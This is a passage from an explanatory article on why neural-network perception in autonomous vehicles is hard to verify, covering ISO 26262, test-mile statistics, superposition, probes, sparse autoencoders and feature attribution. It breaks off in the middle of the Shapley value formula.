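# Why learned perception in autonomous vehicles is hard to verify: feature representation, feature importance and feature independence

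## What learned perception does and why ordinary verification does not fit it

An autonomous vehicle needs a continuously updated description of the lanes, the traffic signals, and the positions and headings of nearby objects. Its perception component produces this description from sensor data. In current designs, this component usually relies on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. Engineers choose the examples and the layout of the network, but training determines which properties of a scene the network responds to, and no design document lists those properties.

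A property of this kind, such as a red light or a pedestrian's outline, is called a feature. To check a perception component, researchers study how the network encodes features (feature representation), how much each feature affects a decision (feature importance) and in what ways features are separate from one another (feature independence). Most of the networks they have inspected are research models, and the findings may not hold for a vehicle in service.

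### One camera frame at a crossing

Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second, about 30 miles per hour, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb at a crossing 40 metres ahead. The car will reach the crossing in roughly three seconds. Each frame from its front camera has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 6.2 million numbers. If the lens has a 60-degree field of view, the pedestrian fills a patch about 70 pixels tall and 20 wide, less than 0.1 per cent of the image.

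The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each unit in the first layer multiplies a small patch of pixels by a set of weights, adds up the results and outputs one number, its activation. The layer applies the same weights across the whole frame, which produces a map of where one local pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. The next layer takes those maps as its input. Dozens of layers later, an activation may depend on a large part of the image and may respond to a pair of legs, or to a pattern that people have no word for.

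The activations of one layer form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction in that space is a particular weighted mix of activations. A hidden feature, which some papers call a latent feature, is a pattern or direction in these activations. Nothing in the network labels it. In older computer vision, engineers wrote the routines that extracted features, such as colour analysis, edge extraction, shape matching and texture, as Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) describe in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review that also draws on workshops with Swedish automotive engineers. A reviewer could read the rule in each routine. Deep networks learn features directly from the data, so a reviewer has no such rule to read.

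The final layers turn activations into candidate boxes, each with a score for every class of object, such as 0.91 for pedestrian and 0.04 for cyclist. A threshold removes low-scoring boxes, another routine merges overlapping ones, and each remaining box is a detection. A tracker then matches the pedestrian's box with boxes from earlier frames to estimate the pedestrian's speed. At ten frames per second, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres between frames, so the estimate takes several frames to stabilise. One missed detection does little harm, but a long run of misses can remove the pedestrian from the track list.

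The planner, the software that computes the car's path, receives only a short record, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, two metres to the right of the lane centre, moving left at 1.4 metres per second". It does not receive the pixels or activations. If the record is wrong, even a flawless planner will compute the wrong path.

Real systems have more parts than this. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) sets out a reference design in which the camera works alongside radar, satellite positioning, motion sensors, a map and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software fuses these inputs, detects and classifies objects, predicts their motion and generates candidate paths, while a parallel checker can reject a path and switch the car to a fallback. The design is a schematic and does not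 describe any particular vehicle in service. As in the simple pipeline above, an engineer can still check between stages whether the pedestrian is on the list.

An end-to-end driving model is one network trained to go from sensor data to a planned path, with no fixed interface between perception and planning. If the car slows near a pedestrian at a crosswalk, someone who sees only the path cannot tell whether the network responded to the person, the painted stripes or the brake lights of the car in front. Some designs add a side output that displays detected objects, but nothing guarantees that the planned path depends on that output.

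### Verification, validation and certification

These words often appear together, and they refer to different activities.

- Verification is the check that a component meets its written specification. If the specification calls for a report of every unobstructed pedestrian within 50 metres in under 200 milliseconds, verification establishes whether the component delivers that.
- Validation is the check that a component built to the specification does what people need on real roads. A detector could meet the 50-metre requirement and still be inadequate, because cars on that road travel too fast to stop in 50 metres or because the authors of the requirement forgot about people lying on the ground.
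- Certification is a formal judgement by someone with the authority to make it, often an assessor from an independent body, that the evidence meets a standard or regulation.

The assessor usually receives the evidence as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ISO 26262 standard codifies how the car industry verifies conventional software. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems.

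For example, a parked car might roll away if its electric parking brake released by accident. From that hazard an engineer derives a requirement that the brake may release only when the driver presses the pedal and the release switch together. The design assigns this job to one software unit with two yes-or-no inputs. A programmer writes a few lines of code, and a tester runs all four combinations of the inputs to confirm that the brake releases only when both are yes. An assessor can trace any line of the code back through the design and requirement to the hazard, or trace the hazard forward to a passed test. Engineers draw this process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and the matching tests going up the right.

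Even where the chain holds, high confidence takes a lot of work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers proved its correctness mathematically. They wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of code, which took 25 to 30 person-years even though they had a precise statement of what the code should do.

### The missing specification of a pedestrian

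Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) gave an early and clear account of what goes wrong with learned components in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. The left side of the standard's V model depends on engineers being able to specify a component's behaviour completely and check each refinement against the level above. In machine learning, a training set replaces that specification, and it is always incomplete. Training does not count as verification either. It fits the network to its examples, so good performance on them is not an independent check.

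It is hard to specify what a perception system should recognize as a pedestrian. "An upright human figure on or near the road" leaves out a wheelchair user, a child crouching to pick up a ball and a person half hidden behind a parked van. A looser definition includes a life-size figure on a bus-shelter advertisement. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, suggest that perception of human categories such as "pedestrian" may be impossible to specify fully, since such categories depend on examples as well as rules. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that developers use machine learning for perception because nobody has a short, explicit statement of the right output for each input.

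Partial specifications are possible. Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This rule could filter out some false detections, such as a lamp post labelled as a person, but it would not catch the more dangerous error, when the network misses a person.

Parts of the chain remain intact. "Identify pedestrians" is a good requirement, and an engineer can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. Engineers can also write detailed requirements for the training data, such as how many images must show people at night, and verify the data against them. The code that runs the network is ordinary software that they can inspect in the usual way. The chain breaks between the requirement and the network's weights, where a conventional project would have a design. A reviewer can say which line of the parking brake's code implements which part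 of its requirement, but nobody can say which part a given weight implements.

Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in the relevant part of ISO 26262, 34 of which apply to individual units of software. About 40% of those unit-level techniques could not be applied to a learned component. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a set of weights. Testers can still inject faults by breaking connections or changing weights at random, and they can still test boundary values from outside the component. Code coverage, a common measure of how much of a program the tests have run, loses most of its value because almost any single image runs all of the code in a simple feed-forward network.

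Retraining makes verification harder because training can settle on different solutions from the same data, and two networks that behave alike may differ greatly in their internal structure. Salay and colleagues pointed out that this makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. They were most worried about end-to-end models, which in their view no longer have separate software units, and they recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage them. They allowed that someone might extract unit-like structure from a trained end-to-end model, but a slightly different training set could change that structure arbitrarily. A milder form of this objection applies to any inventory of a network's features, because the inventory describes one set of weights and an inspector has to show that it still holds after retraining.

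Salay and colleagues did not reject learned perception, since the task may need it. They proposed relaxing the demand for a complete specification and compensating with partial specifications, requirements on the training data, and fault tolerance, such as redundant pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets. Whether such detectors fail at different times is an empirical question.

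### What test miles can show

If nobody can verify the component against a specification, the obvious alternative is to drive the car and count failures. This statistical testing requires no knowledge of how the car works inside, but it is difficult because the worst failures are so rare.

Let p be the unknown chance of a fatality in any one mile, and treat miles as independent of one another. The chance of driving n miles without a fatality is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). To find the largest p that remains compatible with a clean record at the 95% level, set this chance equal to 0.05:

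e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and p ≈ 3/n.

A record of n miles without a failure therefore puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, a result known as the rule of three. For a target of one fatality per 100 million miles, p is 10^(−8), so n must be 300 million miles. The target is close to the rate for ordinary human driving in the United States. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, gives an estimated 1.02 fatalities per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and would need almost 14 years to reach 300 million. If one fatality occurred in that time, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n and the required distance to about 470 million miles.

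The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not a 95% probability that the car is safe enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor must bring in prior beliefs about the car, and with few or no failures to learn from, the answer depends heavily on those beliefs.

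The best-known version of the calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. *Driving to Safety* calculated that a fleet would need 275 million failure-free miles to show that it matched the human fatality rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock regarded this as a lower limit, because real cars will have failures. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it existed, would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for 100 cars. Less severe events require far fewer miles, and by the same failure-free method, 3.9 million would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate of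 reported injuries.

Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. That is ample for comparing injury crashes, but the company says it is still too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatalities. Waymo also combines many software releases in its totals, because separating them would reduce statistical power.

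Pooling miles across a fleet raises a second difficulty, which adding cars cannot fully solve. The formula assumes that neither the vehicle nor its conditions change. A fleet that covers five million miles a week needs 60 weeks to reach 300 million, and a developer who retrains the network during those weeks ends up with miles from different versions of the car. Jackson and colleagues hold that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. Zhao and colleagues are more lenient about small changes, particularly where a simple safety monitor, built without machine learning, keeps the car's overall failure rate steady, but they treat a thoroughly retrained component as a change in the failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that if a fatality occurred in testing, the redesign that followed could make the fatality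 data obsolete.

It seems reasonable to give partial credit for miles driven before a software update. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a way to calculate partial credit when conditions change. An assessor states how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and the method finds the lowest level of confidence in the car that is consistent with that belief and the test record. In their numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old situation could replace about 120 from the new one. That example covers a change from winter to summer with the software held fixed, and they leave software updates to future work. It is therefore still unsettled how much old miles should count after retraining. An assessor would need some reason to believe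 that the new network is no worse, and evidence about its features might provide one.

Test miles are also a limited measure of perception, because a crash-free mile reflects the performance of the whole vehicle and the behavior of others on the road. The network can miss a pedestrian at a crossing without a crash if the pedestrian waits. Counting detection errors directly gives many more events per mile, but successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a hundred frames of one pedestrian provide far less evidence than a hundred independent trials. Salako and Muhammad give a related warning about a safety monitor's repeated decisions, which are at best approximately independent.

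### Representation, importance and independence

The study of features tries to put something readable into the gap between the requirement and the weights.

Feature representation is how a network encodes features in its internal activations. For the pedestrian at the crossing, an inspector would want to know whether some pattern of activations is present when a person is in view and absent otherwise, and whether the same pattern appears for a person in a wheelchair. If it does not appear for the person in the wheelchair, the inspector has found a probable gap without waiting for a crash. A verifier could also treat such patterns as an intermediate level, roughly equivalent to the design in conventional software, and attach requirements and tests to them.

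Feature importance is how much a decision would change if a given feature were changed or removed. Suppose an engineer edits the painted stripes out of the camera frame but leaves the person in. If the pedestrian score falls from 0.91 to 0.35, the stripes were important to the detection, and people who cross elsewhere are at risk. A test set full of marked crossings would not reveal this. Importance helps a verifier decide where to spend limited testing effort and whether a correct detection depends on something that will also be present on another street. It differs from representation, since a network can encode the stripes in detail without using them to score the person.

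Feature independence is a family of properties that share a name:

- Statistical independence: the presence of one feature does not change the probability of the other, which is plainly false of pedestrians and crossing stripes in most collections of street images.
- Functional independence: changing one feature inside the network leaves its processing of the other as it was, so that an engineer could suppress the hidden feature for stripes without disturbing the one for people.
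- Irrelevance to the decision: the output stays the same whatever value the feature takes, as it should when only the colour of the pedestrian's coat changes.
- Separate failure: a miss by one perception channel, meaning one complete path from a sensor to a detection, makes a miss of the same pedestrian by another channel no more likely.

Functional independence, irrelevance to the decision and statistical independence would each let a verifier do less work or claim more. Ten features that are each either present or absent make 1,024 combinations, but if the features were functionally independent all the way to the decision, a tester could examine them more or less one at a time. If coat colour is irrelevant to the decision, results from people in grey coats carry over to people in red ones. Statistical independence is mainly a property of the data. If pedestrians and crossing stripes tend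 to appear together, a network can score well on a test set by relying on the stripes, so the tester has to look for pedestrians away from crossings.

Whether channels fail independently has the largest effect on the numbers in a safety case. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss about one in a million. If both tend to miss the same people, such as those half hidden behind parked vans, the joint rate could be as high as one in 1,000, and the second channel would add almost nothing.

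## Finding the features a network has learned

The most direct way to look for a network's features is to see what each neuron responds to. This sometimes works. In the image classifier InceptionV1, many early neurons respond to a single recognisable pattern, such as a curve (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so an inspector who sees one become active cannot tell which of those things is in the image.

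A likely explanation is superposition. A layer can store more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap a little.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to store three features. It can do so with three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- red light: (1, 0)
- pedestrian: (−0.5, 0.87)
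- traffic cone: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for the features in the scene, each multiplied by that feature's strength. To read out one feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. For two directions of length 1, this calculation gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 between a feature's direction and itself and −0.5 between it and either of the others. Each readout is therefore the feature's own strength minus half the combined strength of the other two.

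| In the scene | Activations | Red light readout | Pedestrian readout | Cone readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red light and pedestrian | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks replace negative readouts with zero. This removes the interference completely when the scene contains one feature. When it contains two, both are read out at half strength. When it contains all three, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty road.

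The first neuron's activation changes when any of the three features appears, and the second's rises for a pedestrian and falls for a cone, so neither neuron responds only to the pedestrian. The network represents the pedestrian as a direction across both neurons, which an inspector who looked at one neuron at a time would not find.

This arrangement causes few problems when features are rare. If each of the three appears in 1% of frames, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of frames. If each appears in half the frames, as might happen at a busy junction with roadworks, two or more appear together in half of them.

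Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained very small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron would represent a single concept.

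The toy networks used artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. However, training minimises an error score, called the loss, which has no separate measure of safety. Wheelchair users are rare in most driving data, so a network would probably learn a clean direction for them only if the developers gave those examples extra weight.

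### Linear probes

If features are directions, an inspector needs a way to find them. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts whether a given feature is present. To build one for red lights, an inspector would:

1. collect images and label each one for whether it shows a red light;
2. run the images through the network, with its weights fixed, and record the activations h at one layer;
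3. fit a direction w and an offset b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for images with a red light and close to 0 for the others, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range;
4. measure the accuracy on images from other drives, since neighbouring frames from one drive are nearly identical.

The fitted w is the probe's estimate of the red-light direction. In the two-neuron example, a probe with direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.25 gives the right answer for seven of the eight possible scenes. It fails only when all three features are present, because no probe can separate that scene from an empty road.

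Inspectors keep probes simple because a large classifier could compute whether there was a red light, much as the later layers of the network might, and its success would be little evidence of what the layer already encodes. A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. If 90% of the images show no red light, a probe that always outputs "no" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two classes, which gives such a probe 50%.

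### Concept vectors for parts of a pedestrian

A concept vector is a direction fitted to a concept people can name, such as a leg. NetDissect (2017) matched single convolutional filters with concepts. Its successor, Net2Vec, fitted combinations of filters to concepts, and TCAV fitted a direction for a whole image, then measured how sensitive the output was to that direction.

In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) adapted Net2Vec to parts of the human body (leg, arm, foot, hand and eye), with pedestrian detection in mind. Schwalbe, who worked at the car-industry supplier Continental and the University of Bamberg, applied the method to three research networks: the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16, and Mask R-CNN, a larger object detector.

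Schwalbe's method in effect applies one small probe at every position of a layer's activation map. This produces a coarse map of where the activations indicate a leg, which the method enlarges to the size of the image and compares with the leg's true position. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two cover together. Net2Vec had scored below 0.05 on body parts, no better than a model that marks every pixel as a leg. Schwalbe raised the scores by changing the training settings, including a loss that directly rewards overlap.

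The fitted directions for related body parts were similar, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Arm was close to hand and leg was close to foot, while eye was the most distinct. Schwalbe then tested whether the encoding depended on how large a person appears in the image. Directions fitted to people of all sizes worked about equally well for distant, middle-distance and close people, after she accounted for the score penalising errors on small objects more heavily. This is useful to a verifier because it suggests that the network does not have one feature for nearby legs and an unrelated, perhaps weaker one for distant legs. It does not show that the final detections are equally good at every distance. The images also came from a general photo collection, not driving footage.

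In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) later used concept vectors to look for people that a detector had missed. They attached models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They then checked the results against the rule that body parts belong to a person. If the internal activations indicate an arm where the detector has reported nobody, the detector has probably missed someone.

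The check was informative but far from reliable. An image with a missed person received a higher alarm score than an image without a missed person about 70% of the time for EfficientDet and 63% for Mask R-CNN, compared with 50% by chance. With a strict threshold, at least 95% of the alarms on EfficientDet were correct, but they covered only about a tenth of the faulty images. Schwalbe and colleagues looked through the worst cases by hand and found that EfficientDet could miss a person whose face was only slightly hidden. A developer could address this specific weakness by collecting more training images.

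The concept models were imprecise, with overlap scores in Mask R-CNN ranging from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could mean that the network encodes wrists poorly, that the example images are biased, or that the concept model's training failed. An inspector who finds no direction for a wheelchair user faces the same ambiguity.

### Sparse autoencoders

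Probes and concept vectors can find only features that somebody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that needs no labels, rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a compact example. The network under inspection sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft. Its last stage divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid and produces 768 activations for each position. Sharma's autoencoder takes such a list of activations, x, and computes

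z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), then x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

The encoder W₁ produces 8,192 coefficients z, one for each dictionary entry, and ReLU is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of the decoder W₂ are the dictionary entries, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

mean (x̂ − x)² + 0.01 × mean |z|.

The first term, the reconstruction loss, penalises differences between the reconstruction and the original. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Without the second term, the autoencoder could mix thousands of entries in each reconstruction, and an inspector would have no reason to expect any of them to mean anything.

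Many recent versions instead use a top-k rule, in which the encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The developer then controls the number of active entries directly, and the training loss can be just the reconstruction term.

Either version can have dead entries. Training updates an entry only when the autoencoder uses it, so an entry that never reaches the top k gets no correction and may stay unused permanently. If half of a 4,096-entry dictionary is dead, only 2,048 entries are left to inspect. A common remedy is to add a loss that trains the unused entries to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

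The entries have no labels, so a person has to work out what each one represents. Sharma collected the 50 image patches that activated each entry most strongly and looked for a common pattern. Some entries matched recognisable parts, such as airliner windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. Others responded to a mixture of things. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and all of its top patches came from the Boeing 737. A similar entry in a driving network might respond to pedestrians only when they are on a marked crossing.

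A single direction may also be too narrow to represent a visual concept. A car looks different from behind and from the side, so an ordinary dictionary may split it into several entries. A block dictionary instead groups directions, for example in fours, and uses or omits each group as a whole. The length of a group's contribution can indicate how strongly the concept is present, while the mix of its directions can encode a variation such as the viewing angle.

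### Dictionaries for three driving world models

Motzkus and Bernhard have trained sparse autoencoders on driving networks that predict trajectories, as have Gagvani and colleagues. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of dictionaries for driving so far, in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*. A driving world model predicts how a scene will develop and plans the car's path. The team studied three research models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM, but no vehicle in service.

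They recorded activations at three layers of each model, which gave nine places to compare. At each place, they trained seven dictionaries, once on 800 scenes and once on 68,538. Three were scalar dictionaries with 4,096 single directions each. The other four were block dictionaries with 1,024 blocks of up to four directions each, so all seven contained the same number of directions. Every dictionary could use 64 entries for each position in the image.

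The one new block design has a decoder that lets a block contribute to neighbouring positions, which suits large continuous things such as roads. The design also corrects its first reconstruction, which can help in cases like the two-neuron example. When a red light and a pedestrian are both in view, the first readout gives each only 0.5, leaving half of the activation unexplained. A second pass over the remainder can raise both values.

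Tao and colleagues scored reconstruction with R², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the dictionary does no better than always giving the average activation. The table shows results for five of the seven dictionaries after training on the larger dataset, averaged over all nine places. The last column is a combined score for eleven semantic tasks.

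| Dictionary | Numbers used per position | R² for activations | R² for changes over half a second | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, plain top-k | 64 | 0.680 | 0.443 | 0.540 |
| Scalar, nested (Matryoshka) | 64 | 0.668 | 0.433 | 0.567 |
| Scalar, built from real activations (archetypal) | 64 | 0.638 | 0.400 | 0.537 |
| Block, plain | 256 | 0.751 | 0.566 | 0.577 |
| Block, spatial | 256 | 0.755 | 0.561 | 0.589 |

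The block dictionaries reconstructed more, but they could use up to four values for every one in a scalar dictionary. The comparison therefore does not show that blocks are better when both types of dictionary can use the same number of values.

Even the best dictionary left about 25% of the activation variance unreconstructed, and the plain scalar one left 32%. For the spatial block dictionary, the missing share was 14% in DriveLaW, 26% in DriveWAM and 33% in SimWAM. Nobody knows how much of the missing variance is noise and how much is features that the driving model uses, and an inspector who reads only the dictionary entries does not see it. The spatial block reconstruction missed an even larger share, about 44%, of the variance in how activations changed over half a second, which might include information about movement.

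To find out what the entries correspond to, Tao and colleagues annotated 300 front-camera images from 50 drives in Singapore, Boston, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh. They used 232 images to choose entries and fit readouts, and 66 to score them. They generated the labels automatically from maps and other perception models. The eleven tasks were:

- locating cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights with a single dictionary entry;
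- judging whether one vehicle is ahead of another, whether it is to the left, whether a vehicle is in a given lane, whether two vehicles share a lane, and whether one is ahead of the other in a shared lane;
- telling red traffic lights from green and stationary cars from moving ones.

Single dictionary entries located most things poorly. For the spatial block dictionary trained on the smaller dataset, the scores were 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars, 0.23 for large vehicles and 0.05 for traffic lights, where 1 is a perfect match between the predicted and labelled areas. The traffic light score is rough because only ten of the images used for scoring contained a labelled traffic light. The labels did not include pedestrians, so the study provides no evidence about how well single entries locate them.

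Relations and states scored higher, averaging about 0.72 and 0.73 for the spatial block dictionary trained on the larger dataset. All but one of those tasks used balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. But these tasks used the whole reconstruction, and the readout received the labelled region of each object, so location and surrounding context could help with the answer. A good score therefore does not mean that the dictionary has an entry for "ahead" or "red".

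The nested scalar dictionary had a higher semantic score than the plain one, even though it reconstructed slightly less. Tao and colleagues warn that their index "describes semantic agreement, not causal relevance". A block can line up with the cars in an image even if the planned path does not depend on that block.

They tested this dependence by intervention, meaning that they changed a hidden feature and observed the effect. They started with SimWAM plans that led to collisions in simulation and looked for edits that would prevent them. The two cases they present in most detail are:

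- A box truck. At layer 15, one block had the best score for locating cars and responded to the backs of cars. Adding a direction within that block made the car approach more slowly and avoid the truck.
- A delivery truck. At layer 7, another block ranked third for locating roads. Removing its contribution slowed and redirected the car, which then missed the truck.

In three runs with different random noise, both edits also passed the simulator's checks on road position, driving direction, time to collision and comfort. Restoring the original activations brought both collisions back. These blocks can therefore affect the planned path.

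It is less clear that the edits corrected a mistaken perception of the truck. In the box-truck case, Tao and colleagues added a direction they had fitted on another scene to favour slowing down. Three random directions in the same block did not prevent the collision, but the fitted direction did, even when they applied it outside the truck's region. In the delivery-truck case, one of three random rotations of the block's contribution also avoided contact. The edits were also about 10 and 2.5 times the overall size of the original activations, so the model may have been operating far outside its normal range.

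The two scenes were also chosen from the successful cases. Tao and colleagues searched for edits in 16 collision cases, eight from SimWAM and eight from DriveLaW. The edits they chose removed the at-fault collision in all three runs for 11 cases, but the resulting plans passed every driving check in all three runs for only six. Each test covered one four-second plan in which the other vehicles followed recorded paths and could not react.

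### What inspection can miss

A probe can find a feature that the network never uses. Suppose a small network's output depends only on v·h, where h is the list of activations and v is a fixed direction. A probe may predict coat colour perfectly from the activations along a direction w at right angles to v. But moving the activations along w does not change v·h, so coat colour has no effect on the output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish methods that observe a network from methods that intervene in it, and a probe only observes.

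In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt a definition under which part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept is in the input and if changing that part also changes the concept's role in the output. They tested dictionary entries in Llama 3.1, a language model. They reproduced the basic steering effects reported in earlier work, but the results were fragile and depended on the layer, the size of the change and the context.

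The names of dictionary entries are also uncertain, because the inspector sees only the 50 patches that activate each entry most strongly. Sharma's test set contained about 1,000 images, or 49,000 patches, so 50 patches are about 0.1% of the total. An entry that responds most strongly to pedestrians might also respond moderately to mailboxes or tree trunks, and the inspector would not know. It would help to look at examples from the whole range of activation and to search for pedestrians that fail to activate the entry.

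Dictionary entries can have plausible names even when there is little in the network for them to describe. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared dictionaries for a trained language model with dictionaries for a copy with random weights. Most entries for the random copy did not reappear when the dictionary was retrained from a different random seed, but entries that do not reappear can still attract plausible explanations.

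This raises the problem of stability. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, points out that different dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction quality and sparsity. In the two-neuron example, the activations for a red light and a pedestrian together are (0.5, 0.87), which is the cone's direction multiplied by −1. A dictionary that allows negative coefficients could reconstruct this scene perfectly as "minus one cone", using fewer entries than the correct description.

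To measure stability, researchers train two dictionaries on the same activations from different random starting points. They pair the entries to maximize overall similarity, then average the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between paired entries. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the distance for a standard top-k dictionary was 0.43 on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and 0.20 on a small language model. A distance of 0.43 is an angle of about 55 degrees, so the typical entry from one run on the vision model had only a loose counterpart in the other. The vision test used only images of rabbits, and the figure could differ for street scenes.

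Archetypal dictionaries, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, restrict each entry to a blend of real activations, with at most a small adjustment. They had produced more consistent results on vision models, but Brzozowski and Chung found that the consistency came from starting both runs with identical dictionaries. When they gave a standard dictionary the same fixed start, its distance on the vision model fell to 0.07, compared with 0.24 for the archetypal version. On the language model, archetypal dictionaries with different random starts converged more slowly than standard ones.

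*Aligned Training* (2026), a companion paper, reports that dictionaries become more stable when the weights that determine when an entry is active are linked to the direction that the entry adds back. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that many entries in language-model dictionaries reappear across training runs, though others do not. An inspector could train several dictionaries and rely only on the entries that recur, provided each run starts from a different point. Tao and colleagues used a single random seed for all their dictionaries, so it is not known whether a different seed would produce anything like the block they edited in the box-truck case.

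Finally, nobody can show that a dictionary is complete. Ronge and colleagues discuss a dictionary with about 34 million entries that Anthropic built for one layer of a language model. Its developers believed that a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger, and they did not define precisely what a complete set would be.

A dictionary can have a high reconstruction score and still miss rare features, because they add very little to the total variance. Suppose a wheelchair user appears in one frame in 10,000 and shifts the activations as far from their average as a typical frame does. That feature accounts for about 0.01% of the variance. If a dictionary with an R² of 0.7548 lost its entry for wheelchair users, its score would fall to about 0.7547. To find out whether the network encodes wheelchair users, an inspector would do better to collect images of them and train a probe.

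## Measuring which features drive a decision

Researchers use attribution and intervention to learn what drives a decision, because a probe cannot show whether a network uses a feature. Attribution divides the credit for one output, such as a pedestrian score of 0.9, among inputs or hidden features. Intervention changes either inputs or hidden features like those that Tao and colleagues edited.

An intervention measures how the network behaves on one altered input. An attribution summarizes the network's behavior by dividing credit for a decision among the features, so its meaning depends on the rule for dividing the credit. Some rules use the results of many interventions, while others use only the network's derivatives.

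### Two features that overlap

An engineer could remove a pedestrian's body outline from a frame, or the crossing context around it, and record the detection confidence each time.

| Body outline | Crossing context | Detection confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 |
| Present | Absent | 0.8 |
| Absent | Present | 0.6 |
| Present | Present | 0.9 |

The simplest way to measure importance is to start from the full frame, remove one feature at a time, and record how far the confidence falls. Removing the outline lowers the confidence by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and removing the context lowers it by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. These drops add up to 0.4, but removing both features lowers the confidence by 0.9, to zero. Removing one at a time understates their importance because each feature can largely substitute for the other.

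The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members, deals with this by averaging over the orders in which features could arrive. If the outline comes first, it adds 0.8 and the context then adds 0.1. If the context comes first, it adds 0.6 and the outline then adds 0.3. The averages are 0.55 for the outline and 0.35 for the context, which together make up the full 0.9. For n features, the value of feature i is

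φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

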